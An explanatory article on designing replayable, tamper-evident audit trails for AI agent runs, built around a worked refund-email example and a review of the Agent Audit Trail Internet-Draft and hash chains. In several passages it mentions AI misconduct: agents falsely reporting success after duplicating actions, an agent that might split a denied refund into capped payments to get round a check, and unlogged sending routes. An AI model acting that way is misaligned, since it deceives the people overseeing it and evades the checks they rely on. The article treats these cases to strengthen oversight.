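# Replayable audit trails for AI agent runs

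## What an audit trail for an agent run is

An audit trail for an AI agent is an ordered record of the agent's actions, the decisions of any checks on those actions, and the results. An organisation keeps it so that someone who wasn't involved in the work can later reconstruct what happened. A trail is replayable if it contains enough information for software to step through all or part of the work again. Accountants and computer security staff used audit trails long before AI agents existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields. The record is more necessary with agents because they choose their own steps. A customer service agent, for example, may look up an order, issue a refund and email the customer while no employee is watching.

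### An agent run, step by step

An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Such actions include sending an email to a colleague and completing a financial transaction on the user's behalf, two examples from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program passes that text to the tools and brings back the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, calls this program the "agent harness" and uses "the agent" to mean the harness and the model together.

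A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task, from the request to the last action. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The harness gives the model this message and the shop's instructions. The model responds with a *tool call*, a structured request to a piece of software, in this case to look up the order. The order system returns the date and price, the harness adds them to the model's input, and the model makes another tool call, this time to refund the order.

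The refund is a *consequential action*, a tool call that changes something outside the agent, such as money, messages, files or permissions. A careful shop first checks it against a *policy*, a rule in code or in words about what the agent may do, such as a cap on the size of refunds. Checking one proposed action against one policy produces a *verdict*: allow, deny or escalate to a person. If the verdict is "allow", the payment system processes the refund and returns a confirmation or an error. The model then drafts an email to the customer. Sending it is a second consequential action, which may need its own check, and the run ends once the email is sent.

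### Logs, traces, transcripts and audit trails

A run like this leaves several records behind, and people use the names for them loosely.

An ordinary application log consists of short lines that a program writes for its operators. *Audit Trails*, a chapter in a security handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a sample from a mail system. Each message has two lines, which give its sender, size, recipient, delay and status ("Sent"). An operator can see from them that the system is sending mail. If the shop's refund email were logged this way, an investigator could tell that a message went to the customer's address, but not what it promised, which refund it concerned or whether anyone had approved it.

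A debugging trace records much more detail. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a trace of one turn of an agent's work as showing each model response with its input and output, each tool call with its arguments and result, and the duration and status of every step. One example covers a 97-second turn in which three agents produced 11 model responses and made 10 tool calls. OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* also includes guardrails (automatic checks) and handoffs between agents, and recommends traces to developers who are still debugging an agent's behaviour. The design reflects that purpose. OpenAI's software builds the trace after the turn ends, so the agent's answer can appear before its trace is ready. The delay hardly matters to a developer, but it matters to an auditor because a refund can go out before any trace of it exists, and if the system crashes in between, the trace may never be created.

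The *transcript*, also called a trajectory, is the raw sequence of messages, model outputs, tool calls and tool results in a run. It has two weaknesses as evidence. First, the agent's account of a result can differ from the result. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends its transcript by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Second, stored transcripts often omit parts of the run. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) uses 900 stored runs from three agent test suites and notes that the logs of one suite, SHADE-Arena, lack the arguments of the tool calls. Without arguments, the record of a refund call, for example, doesn't show the amount.

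Here, an *audit trail* is the ordered record of actions, verdicts and outcomes that an organisation keeps so that others can examine the run later. Much of it can come from the transcript, but the transcript may not show that a check in the harness allowed an action, or which manager approved a refund in another system. Those details have to come from elsewhere. NIST's glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, while an *audit trail* must also let a reader reconstruct and examine the sequence of events from its beginning to its results, which even a very long log may not do.

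### The older idea

Computer security specialists worked out most of the basic requirements for audit trails with human users in mind. The NIST handbook chapter recommends that each event record include the time, the user, the program or command, and the result. It distinguishes these event logs from keystroke monitoring, which records everything a user types and everything the computer returns. An agent's transcript is similar to a keystroke monitoring record. The chapter also recommends digital signatures or write-once storage, because intruders try to cover their tracks by editing the log. One use it lists for audit trails is distinguishing operator errors, in which the system did exactly what someone instructed, from errors in the system itself. With an agent, the model may also choose a bad action even when the instructions are sensible and the code is sound.

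The question of authority is also old. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, which covers computers holding classified or sensitive information, includes a control objective that calls for enough detail to trace an event to the person or process that acted, or on whose behalf the action was taken, wording that already allows for software acting for someone else.

Financial auditors have a more demanding test of adequacy. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issues International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 230, which national bodies adopt with additions. AUASB's *Compiled Auditing Standard ASA 230* (2022) is the Australian version, and IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023) is the Irish one. The standard requires auditors' own working papers to be sufficient for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand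 what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained, and what they concluded on significant matters, including the judgements behind those conclusions. It defines an experienced auditor as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the applicable rules, and the client's business and industry. For an agent run, the equivalent reader would be an engineer or investigator who understands agents and the refund business but had nothing to do with this refund.

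Several of the detailed audit rules carry over easily to agent runs. Auditors must record who performed the work and when, and who reviewed it. They must write their papers promptly because, as IAASA explains, documentation written after the event is likely to be less accurate. An oral explanation is not adequate support on its own. In Ireland, auditors must complete the final file within 60 days of the auditor's report. Once the file is complete, nobody may discard any of it before the retention period ends, and anyone who changes it must document why, when, and who made and reviewed the change. Designers of agent records use hash chains for the same purpose. Each record contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so later alterations can be detected.

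The provision that auditors need not keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking fits agents badly. It is reasonable for people whose work ends in a single signed report, since a discarded draft has had no effect on anyone. But an agent acts throughout its run. If it first tried to refund twice the price and a check denied the call, that failed attempt may be the most informative entry in the run.

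### Auditability in the 2026 Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) comes closest to an agreed statement of the idea for agents. It followed a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026, and its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, included AI companies, government safety institutes, academics and civil society groups. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is auditability, which requires that an agent's decisions and actions remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties", both during execution and afterwards.

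The practical guidance makes agent developers responsible for building the logging and an interface through which users can inspect what the agent did for them. The logs should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The advice on rejected plans is the opposite of ISA 230's. Deployers, the organisations that put the agent to work, configure the logging for their own setting, protect the logs, make tampering evident, and use monitoring and alerts to respond to incidents. When several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them has to keep the trail coherent.

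In the shop example, the agent's developer must make it possible to record the amount of each refund, and the shop, as the deployer, must switch the recording on and look after the records. Neither can make up for the other's failure, so if the developer's software never captures the amount, the shop can't recover it by changing a setting. One problem with this division is that the deployer keeps the evidence even when the deployer is the one under investigation.

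The guidance leaves much open. The developer's list does not mention the verdicts of policy checks, and a separate principle, traceable identity, covers which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Bengio and colleagues find regulators and standards bodies converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. However, they describe their findings as exploratory, and some of the texts they cite, such as the record-keeping article of the EU AI Act, deal with AI systems in general. The principle seems to reflect agreement on what a record should achieve, with its contents still to be settled.

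### Four meanings of "replay"

People use "replay" for four different operations, and an incident from *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) helps distinguish them. Chronicle is a tool for recording agent runs and testing code against them. In one of its six test incidents, a small demonstration agent issues a refund whose amount comes from the order's ID number. The fix is a flat cap in the refund tool.

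In *full replay*, the software reruns the agent's code but takes every model and tool output from the record, so it doesn't call a model or move any money. This shows what the code did at each step, given those outputs. The replay can diverge from the original run if a step also read something that wasn't recorded, such as a clock or a database.

In *cut-point replay*, chosen steps run live with new code, and the rest come from the record. Here, the recorded refund call, including the wrong amount, goes to a refund tool that has the cap, to test whether the cap would have stopped this incident. Chawla and Koul point out that ordinary tracing cannot test this, because a trace only shows what happened and does not let a developer change one component while holding everything else fixed.

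A *live rerun* starts the agent again on the same task, with new calls to the model and the tools. It can show how the agent tends to behave on such a task, but it is a poor guide to what happened in a particular run. Chawla and Koul give three reasons: a model's output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, the tools read data that has since changed, and retries alter the number of steps. A few reruns can also miss an intermittent fault. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. A fault that occurs in one run in four therefore has the same chance of not appearing in three reruns.

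In *policy re-evaluation*, a person or program checks whether a recorded action complies with a policy, without running the agent again. The policy may be newer than the run. Nagarajan and colleagues study this case, using rules in plain language and a verdict of violation or no violation. In their example, an organisation wants to know whether any of its agents ever emailed an address the user had not mentioned. A violation of a later rule does not show that the agent broke the rule in force at the time.

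Continuing an interrupted run from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's working state) is also a different operation, because the agent can take new actions.

### The accountability questions

When a refund goes wrong, asking who is accountable usually involves several questions, and a record that answers one may not help answer another.

- What did the agent do? The answer needs the tool calls with their arguments, and confirmation from the payment or mail system that the action took effect.
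- In what order did it act? An email that promises a refund means something different if it went out before the payment failed.
- Which agent acted? One agent may hand part of a task to another, and both may use the same account.
- Under whose authority did it act? This could be the customer, an employee who approved the refund, or a standing permission from the shop.
- What did the checks decide? A useful answer includes the verdict and the version of the policy behind it.
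- Why did the agent choose this action? The model may have written down reasons, but whether those reasons produced the choice is a further matter.
- Was the rule right? A refund can fall below the cap, pass every check and still go to someone who had no claim to it.
- Who is responsible? The shop, the developer of the agent, the company behind the model and the employee who gave the approval may all have had a part in the refund, and their contracts and the law bear on the answer as much as the record does.

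## What to record when an agent drafts and sends a refund email

In this constructed example, an online shop owes a customer $42 for order 1875, which never arrived. The shop's agent looks up the order, mistakes the order number for the amount, and proposes a refund of $1,875 along with an email promising that sum. The shop pays refunds by bank transfer, so its payment system doesn't compare the amount with what the customer paid. Two coded rules apply. The recipient rule allows an email only to the address on the order, and the refund cap sends any refund above $100 to a person.

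| No. | Time | Supplied by | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05 | Mail gateway | Request from dana@example.com: "Order 1875 never arrived. Please refund me." |
| 2 | 14:02:09 | Order system | Order 1875, price $42.00, carrier lost the parcel, customer's address dana@example.com |
| 3 | 14:02:21 | Harness | Model and prompt versions. Draft email: "We have refunded $1,875." Refund call: order 1875, amount 1875.00. Email call: dana@example.com, draft text |
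| 4 | 14:02:22 | Policy engine | Recipient rule, version 5: allow, address matches order. Refund cap, version 3: escalate, 1875.00 is above 100.00 |
| 5 | 14:09:40 | Review tool | R. Okafor viewed the order, the draft and both calls, changed the amount to 42.00 and the text to "$42", and approved both |
| 6 | 14:09:41 | Policy engine | Recipient rule, version 5: allow. Refund cap, version 3: allow, 42.00 is not above 100.00 |
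| 7 | 14:09:43 | Payment system | Paid $42.00 for order 1875, request key rf-7c1, receipt p-882 |
| 8 | 14:09:46 | Mail gateway | Delivered to dana@example.com, full text "We have refunded $42", message number m-340 |

At 14:02:22 the recipient rule allowed an email that promised $1,875, because the rule compares only addresses. The harness held the email until someone had settled the refund it described, so the promise didn't reach the customer. If the harness had treated the two calls as unrelated, it would have sent the email immediately, with a valid "allow" on record. The records therefore need a shared identifier that links the email to the refund.

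### What each field is for

Leaving a field out can make a whole group of questions unanswerable. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this in *Auditable Agents*. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds.

Without the *request*, an investigator can't tell whether the customer wanted a refund or a replacement parcel. The origin of the instruction matters too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes it among the inputs to a policy check, because an instruction may come from the person the agent acts for or from text the agent retrieved. The *evidence read* shows where the $1,875 came from. The order system returned $42.00, so the agent misread a correct record. If the system had returned $1,875, the fault would have been in the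 shop's data. The trail must hold the returned values themselves, because staff may later edit the order.

The *model and prompt version* let the shop search for other runs that may contain the same mistake and work out whether a later fix would have prevented it.

The *full draft* shows what the agent was going to tell the customer, and the *tool arguments* show how much it was going to refund. The two agree here, but an agent could refund $42 while promising the customer $1,875. Nian and colleagues call an action "covered" if it appears in the log and "recoverable" only if the log has enough fields to reconstruct it. A line reading "refund issued, order 1875" covers the refund but omits the amount, so the refund can't be reconstructed from that line alone.

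For the checks, the *policy identifier and version* show which rule was in force at 14:02. The *inputs to the check* show what the verdict was based on. The recipient rule used two addresses, so its "allow" doesn't mean that anyone examined the amount. The *verdict and reason* show why the refund waited seven minutes for a person.

If the trail omits the *reviewer and edits*, the $42 refund looks like the agent's own work, and the shop counts a failure as a success. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, also stores the prompt that the approver saw. That prompt would show whether Okafor had the order price on screen, but not how carefully she read it.

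The *exact content sent* shows what the shop told the customer, and the *receipt* from the payment or mail system is evidence that the call took effect. A receipt is most useful when a system other than the agent writes it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a mail gateway lists four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's own log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that wasn't logged, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. To settle such cases, the paper recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message.

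### Draft, approved version and sent version

The trail holds three versions of the email: the agent's draft, the version Okafor approved, and the version that left the mail gateway. Comparing the first two shows what Okafor corrected, in this case a single number. Comparing the last two shows whether the customer received what Okafor approved. An investigator who had only the sent version would miss the agent's mistake, and one who had only the draft would conclude that the shop had promised $1,875.

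Suppose Okafor corrects the amount in the email to $42 and clicks "approve", and the harness then instructs the model to send the approved email. The model writes the tool call from scratch, with its original draft still in its input, and fills in $1,875 again. A trail that stores approval as a plain yes or no would correctly record that Okafor approved the email at 14:09:40 and that the gateway sent it at 14:09:46, but it would not show that the sent text differed from the approved text.

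The shop can prevent this by tying the approval to the exact arguments of the call. When Okafor approves, the review tool computes a hash of the text, a short value that changes if the text does, and stores it with the recipient's address. The mail gateway computes its own hash of the outgoing text and blocks the message if the two hashes differ.

In the case from Zhao and colleagues, an authorisation server, which issues permissions, logged a user's approval of one recipient and one attachment. Four seconds later, the gateway logged a delivery to the same recipient, with a matching hash that it had computed from the attachment. But the policy in that case requires a hash of only the attachment, so it wouldn't catch a changed refund amount, which would be in the body of the email.

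A hash can show that two texts differ but not how, so the shop must keep the texts as well. Mail software may also add a footer after the approval, so the hashes differ for a harmless reason. To avoid this, the reviewer can approve the finished message, or the shop can convert both versions to a standard form before comparing them. EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), does the same with approved and observed changes. It also limits each approval to one execution and cancels it if the target, the value or the surrounding state changes. For example, if someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer counts. Similarly, if a colleague refunds order 1875 by hand while the agent's refund is waiting, Okafor's approval should lapse.

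The shop should also have its review tool, not the agent, write the approval entry. In the case from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation for another email under a user's account, but the authorisation server's log, which was complete for the period, held no matching approval. The firm's policy required one, so the email violated the policy despite the logged confirmation. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) makes a more general proposal, in which a layer outside the agent checks its interactions and produces the audit events.

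### Denied and abandoned actions

The $1,875 refund was never made, but it explains the events after 14:02:22. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends recording every decision, whether or not the action goes ahead, and keeping the human's decision with the agent's proposal. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent changes the content, and a person approves the second attempt. If only the approved email is on file, an auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed the problem or tried to get round the check.

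A worse case could arise if the cap denied the $1,875 refund outright and the agent then proposed eighteen refunds of $100 and one of $75. Each would pass, because the cap applies to single refunds. Nineteen payments on one order would look odd anyway, but the record of the denied call would show that the agent was still trying to pay $1,875.

Some proposals lapse because the reviewer goes home, the customer withdraws the request, or the harness crashes before the check finishes. The trail should close each of these with an entry such as "expired" or "withdrawn", because a gap is ambiguous. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure doesn't distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that the system failed to record, and they suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. A pattern in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) does something similar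 for single actions, with an entry before the action, another after it, and a separate one for errors. If the trail contains an entry before a refund and none after it, someone has to find out what happened.

### When nobody knows whether the message went out

Suppose the harness passes the corrected email to the mail gateway and the connection times out. *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the call failed before it did anything, it is still running, or it finished but a later check can't yet find the result. Resending the email is right in the first case, but in the other two the customer would get two emails. The timeout doesn't show which case occurred, so the trail should record the outcome as "unknown" rather than "failed".

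Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate actions after a fault. Li built six simulated services, introduced faults, and compared the agents' actions with a ledger of what had taken effect. The simulated mail service copies the awkward features of real email. A repeated call sends a second message, sent messages can't be recalled, and searches of the Sent folder lag by 120 seconds. Across all the services, six leading models caused duplicates in 0.5% of episodes when a request had succeeded but its acknowledgement was lost, because they usually checked before retrying. The same models caused duplicates in 56% of episodes when the first request was still on its way.

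Li proves that checking first can't solve the second problem. After a timeout, the request may be lost, in which case the agent must resend it to complete the task, or it may only be delayed. Until a delayed request arrives, every search comes back empty in both cases. An agent that resends lost requests will therefore also resend a delayed one if the delay is long enough, and the customer will get two emails.

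Waiting helps only if the delay has a known limit. When Li fixed the delay at 90 seconds, a policy that assumed a limit of 120 seconds completed the task without duplicates in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy that assumed a limit of one hour did so in only 84%.

A better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. If the harness submits the email twice under one key, a service that supports keys sends it only once. In Li's experiments, duplicates fell from 28% of episodes to 4% when every service accepted keys. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry.

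The harness should therefore create the key, record it before the first attempt, and reuse the recorded key for every retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If the harness recalculated such a key for a late retry, the time block might have changed, and the service would then treat the retry as a new request.

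Services also treat keys differently. According to the payment company Stripe's documentation, *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its API saves the first response and returns it on every retry, even if that response was a server error. Stripe rejects a repeated request whose parameters differ from the original, so a retry couldn't turn $42 into $1,875 under the same key. However, Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. If a refund timed out on Friday and the harness retried it on Monday, the customer could receive the money twice, so the trail should include the time of each attempt.

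Whoever later finds the email in the gateway's log should add a new entry with the outcome and its source, and leave the "unknown" entry in place. The agent's closing report is a poor source, because in Li's experiments agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had caused a duplicate.

Sometimes the logs can't show whether an email was approved. In the case from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's entry for one email lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs, and the authorisation server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration, so they call the email's approval "undecidable". Calling it a violation would be a mistake, because the email may have been approved and the record lost.

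### Running the checks again

Policy re-evaluation is easy for the refund cap because version 3 amounts to one line of code that escalates amounts above $100 and allows the rest. An auditor who loads version 3 and enters the recorded amounts gets "escalate" for 1875.00 and "allow" for 42.00, as in records 4 and 6. Suppose the shop has since raised the cap to $2,000 in version 4. An auditor who used version 4 by mistake would get "allow" for 1875.00 and conclude that the policy engine had wrongly held up the refund.

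A coded rule is only certain to give the same result if it receives the same inputs. If the recipient rule looked up the customer's address again during replay and the customer had since changed it, the rule would deny an email that it had originally allowed. The trail must therefore record the address as it stood at 14:02.

Neither rule checks the email's text. To catch false promises, the shop might add a written policy, such as "the email must not promise more than the shop owes", and have a language model apply it. The model can reach different verdicts on the same email. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five models judge stored agent transcripts at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. When identical requests were repeated, between 0.7% and 6.8% of pairs of verdicts disagreed, depending on the model. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol,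 the most capable of the five, was 6.3%. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found that judges comparing the quality of two answers changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts, even with the model version fixed. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many transcripts on which human annotators had disagreed, so verdicts on a case as plain as $1,875 against $42 may be more stable.

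The layout of the policy can also affect the verdict. Weng and colleagues moved a policy's exceptions to the front without changing its meaning, and this flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate for identical reruns, though GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such increase. Adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers and review committee notes, flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts. A shop that includes the policy version in the judge's prompt to help auditors may therefore change some verdicts, so it is safer to record the version in a separate field.

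The trail for a model judge must include the complete prompt, with the policy text and the email, as well as the model version, the settings, the raw output and the method used to turn that output into a verdict. The method matters because a judge can return malformed output that software can't read, as Gemini 3 Flash often did when Weng and colleagues tested it. A shop has to decide whether its harness should retry, deny or escalate when this happens, and record which the harness did.

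Rerunning the judge produces a new verdict, but the stored verdict remains the evidence of what the check decided at the time. To test how consistent that verdict is, an auditor can rerun the judge several times and report how many runs gave each result. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns for published rankings of models. Rerunning may become impossible if the model is withdrawn, as happened when the cloud platform withdrew an older Gemini Pro version during Ayyagari's study.

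### How a real decision log compares

Ordinary software already does some of this record-keeping. Open Policy Agent checks requests against policies written as code, and the log fields described in its *Decision Logs* documentation match part of the refund trail.

| Refund trail | Decision log |
|---|---|
| Policy identifier and version | `path` for the rule, `revision` for the bundle of policies |
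| Inputs to the check | `input` |
| Verdict | `result`, which can hold any value, including "escalate" |
| Reason | `ids` and `rule_labels` for the rules that applied, if the policy's authors supplied them |
| Results of outside lookups | `nd_builtin_cache` |
| Request, evidence read, model and prompt version, draft, tool arguments | Only if the harness includes them in `input` |
| Reviewer and edits, content sent, receipt | No dedicated field |

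The decision log is a good source for records 4 and 6. Each decision has an identifier that the program also returns to the harness, which can copy it into its records of the review, the payment and the email. The log alone would show that the cap escalated $1,875 and later allowed $42, but not who made the correction or what the customer received.

The `nd_builtin_cache` field deals with the problem of the changed address by storing the results of lookups that might come out differently next time, such as a web request for customer details. Its stated purposes include "decision replay". But if a log entry is too large to upload, the program drops this field and sends the rest, so the log still contains the verdict but not all the data an auditor would need to reproduce it.

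Operators can also deliberately mask or erase sensitive fields, and the log lists which ones. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that action records be "minimal enough for privacy", which is a good reason to mask a customer's phone number. But masking the email address would make it impossible to re-evaluate the recipient rule.

Dropping whole decisions from the log is riskier. One example in Open Policy Agent's documentation drops requests that a particular rule allowed. If the shop did the same for its refund cap, the log would contain the $1,875 escalation but no "allow" for the $42 refund, so that correct refund would look like a breach of the cap. Open Policy Agent can also drop decisions that exceed the operator's rate limit. An auditor who finds no entry for a check therefore needs the log's settings before concluding that the check never ran.

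## The Agent Audit Trail draft and tamper-evident records

The record of the refund email has so far been a table the shop designed itself, so an outside investigator would have to learn its layout before checking anything in it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single format for all agents and links the records in a hash chain. The chain lets a reader detect many later edits, but it can't show that the trail was complete or true when it was first written.

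### Status and rival formats

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI Ltd published version 00 in March 2026 and version 01 on August 19. Version 01 expires on February 19, 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Its header gives the intended status as "Standards Track", but this is only Sharif's aim. The IETF's status page for version 00 lists it as an individual draft with no stream, meaning that no IETF group had taken it on.

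Several other Internet-Drafts, also works in progress, cover similar ground. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that runs the log signs each entry, so an agent can't forge its own trail. *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) reduces a run to one value that a third party can recompute. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* defines a common format for agent transcripts, and GAR defines session records and audit packages for regulators. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) describes how several systems could each write part of a record and pass on the context that links the parts. An IETF working group backs another draft, AIMS. According to Zhao and colleagues, AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields omit details such as an email's recipient.

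Formal standards on logging are also close to completion, and Sharif appears to have misidentified two of them. The draft describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on AI life cycle processes and the European prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency. Zhao and colleagues list ISO/IEC 24970 as "AI system logging", at the final-draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 as the logging part of a framework on trustworthy AI. The draft's claim to match these standards is therefore weak evidence that it does.

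### What a record contains

Each record is a JSON object, which is text made up of named fields. Version 01 requires twelve fields, shown here for the moment when the refund cap held the $1,875 refund.

| Field | Purpose | Value for the refund cap's check |
|---|---|---|
| `record_id` | Identifies the record | A random identifier |
| `timestamp` | Time of the event | 14:02:22 |
| `agent_id` | Identifies the agent | The shop's refund agent |
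| `agent_version` | Version of the agent's software | 2.1.0 |
| `session_id` | Identifies the run | The run for Dana's request |
| `action_type` | Kind of event | `decision` |
| `action_detail` | Further fields, depending on the type | The category of decision |
| `outcome` | Result | `escalated` |
| `trust_level` | How well others can verify the agent's identity, from L0 to L4 | L2 |
| `record_phase` | Whether the record came before, during or after the action | `pre_execution` |
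| `parent_record_id` | Identifier of the previous record | The record of the order lookup |
| `prev_hash` | Fingerprint of the previous record | 64 characters |

The seven action types are `tool_call`, `tool_response`, `decision`, `delegation` (handing work to another agent), `escalation`, `error` and `lifecycle` (events such as the start and end of a session). The five outcomes are `success`, `failure`, `timeout`, `denied` and `escalated`.

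The mandatory fields include the version of the agent's software but not the model, which has an optional field, or the policy. The policy appears only in `policy_ref`, an optional part of decision records. It has no separate version field, although Sharif's example puts the version in the policy's name, "payment-policy-v3.2". A trail could therefore meet every requirement of the draft and show only that some rule escalated the refund. An auditor couldn't tell whether that rule was version 3 of the cap or the looser version 4.

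Sharif recommends adding reason codes to denials at the higher trust levels. The nine standard codes cover cases such as a revoked agent or a payee under sanctions. None covers an amount above a limit, but a shop may define its own codes. A shop that adopts the format should also make the policy name and version mandatory in its own rules.

### Before, during or after the action

The `record_phase` field is the main change in version 01. Sharif credits developers who had built software on version 00 and noticed the gap.

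Under version 00, the record of a denied action could look the same whether the check ran before or after the action. Suppose the refund cap denied the $1,875 refund outright, and the trail holds a decision record with the outcome `denied` and the time 14:02:22. The harness may have run the check, written the record and never called the payment system. Or it may have paid the refund at 14:02:21 and run the check a second later. Version 01 therefore requires denied and escalated decisions, and denied delegations, to carry the value `pre_execution`. For systems that count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, it also requires a pre-execution record before any action that moves money, sends a message or otherwise changes something outside the agent, and another record with the result afterward.

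The field is still only a statement by whoever writes the record, and it can easily be wrong. In Sharif's worked example, a transfer of £500, the record of a sanctions check is marked `pre_execution` but includes the time the check took, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before the check ran. The `timestamp` field doesn't show when the record was written, because it holds the time of the event.

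An external timestamp is better evidence. An outside service called a timestamping authority returns a signed token showing that data existed at a certain time. If the token for the denial dates from 14:02:22 and the payment system's first payment on the order came at 14:09:43, the denial came first. The shop would still need the payment system's log to show that no $1,875 payment followed, since a harness can record a denial and then pay anyway.

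The timing rule also has a loophole. It covers records of the type `decision`, but a harness could record the same denial as a `tool_call` with the outcome `denied`, or the same referral to a person as an `escalation`. The draft allows any phase for those types, at least outside high-risk systems, so a harness could conform without recording its denials in advance.

Pre-execution records created another problem by giving `success` a second meaning. Sharif defines it as an action that completed as intended, but in a pre-execution record it means that a check authorised the action. The trail for the corrected refund would contain `success` at 14:09:41, when the cap allowed $42, and again at 14:09:43, when the payment system paid it. A program that counted successes would count two refunds. If the harness crashed between those moments, the trail would show `success` for a refund that might never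 have happened. Anyone searching the trail has to read the outcome together with the phase. A separate outcome such as "authorised" would avoid the confusion, but the draft's list doesn't have one.

### Who writes the record

Sharif lets the agent write its own records at trust levels L0 and L1. From L2 upwards, Sharif recommends but does not require that a separate component write them, such as a gateway that records each request before forwarding it. A field called `recording_component` identifies the writer, and if it is absent, readers must assume that the agent wrote the record itself.

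Agent frameworks normally record their own runs. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. It also found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, lost information with no malice involved. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent three, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection message. For this reason or a similar one, the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls the model had made, although each record looked complete.

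The separate recorder's position also determines which calls it captures. A gateway in front of the payment and mail systems would have missed the calls that SWE-agent rejected, because they never left the harness. Dai and colleagues noticed them because they kept a second log of the messages between the harness and the model. The shop can use a gateway log to establish which refunds went out, but not what else the model tried to do.

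Sharif argues that a separate component has no incentive to omit or alter records, but that depends on who runs it. If the team responsible for the refund agent also runs the gateway, the team still has the same reasons to hide a mistake. Zhao and colleagues treat the agent and the team that runs it as one party, and count a gateway as independent only if that team does not control it.

### The hash chain on three records

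The draft computes its hashes with SHA-256, a standard function whose output is always 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different input with a given hash. Two programs may write the same JSON object with its fields in a different order, which would change the hash, so each record first goes through the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). This puts fields, numbers and text into one fixed form. For record N, the formula is:

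prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

Here, "hex" means writing the hash as 64 characters. The first record in a session has no predecessor, so its `prev_hash` is empty.

Three records from the refund email, simplified so that they follow one another directly, would look like this:

| Record | Event | `prev_hash` |
|---|---|---|
| A, 14:02:22 | Refund cap escalates the $1,875 refund, and the harness holds the email | Hash of the record before A |
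| B, 14:09:41 | Both rules allow the corrected refund and email | Hash of A |
| C, 14:09:46 | Mail gateway delivers the email | Hash of B |

Suppose an employee wants to hide the agent's mistake and changes the outcome in A from `escalated` to `success`. A verifier computes the hash of the altered A, finds that it differs from the hash stored in B, and reports a break. The employee could put the new hash into B, but that changes B, so the hash stored in C no longer matches. The employee would have to update the stored hash in every later record as well.

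Deleting B also breaks the chain, because C still contains the hash of B but now follows A. Swapping two records or inserting a new one between them causes a similar mismatch.

An edit to the last record in a hash chain goes unnoticed, since no later record contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their own chain by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the edit and the deletion of the final event.

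In Sharif's draft, each session should end with a closing record that contains a count of the records and a "session hash" computed from all the `prev_hash` values. Adding a closing record after C makes an edit to C visible, but nothing then protects the closing record. The session hash adds no protection inside the file, because anyone can recompute it from the records, but the shop can store this one short value elsewhere.

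### What the chain misses

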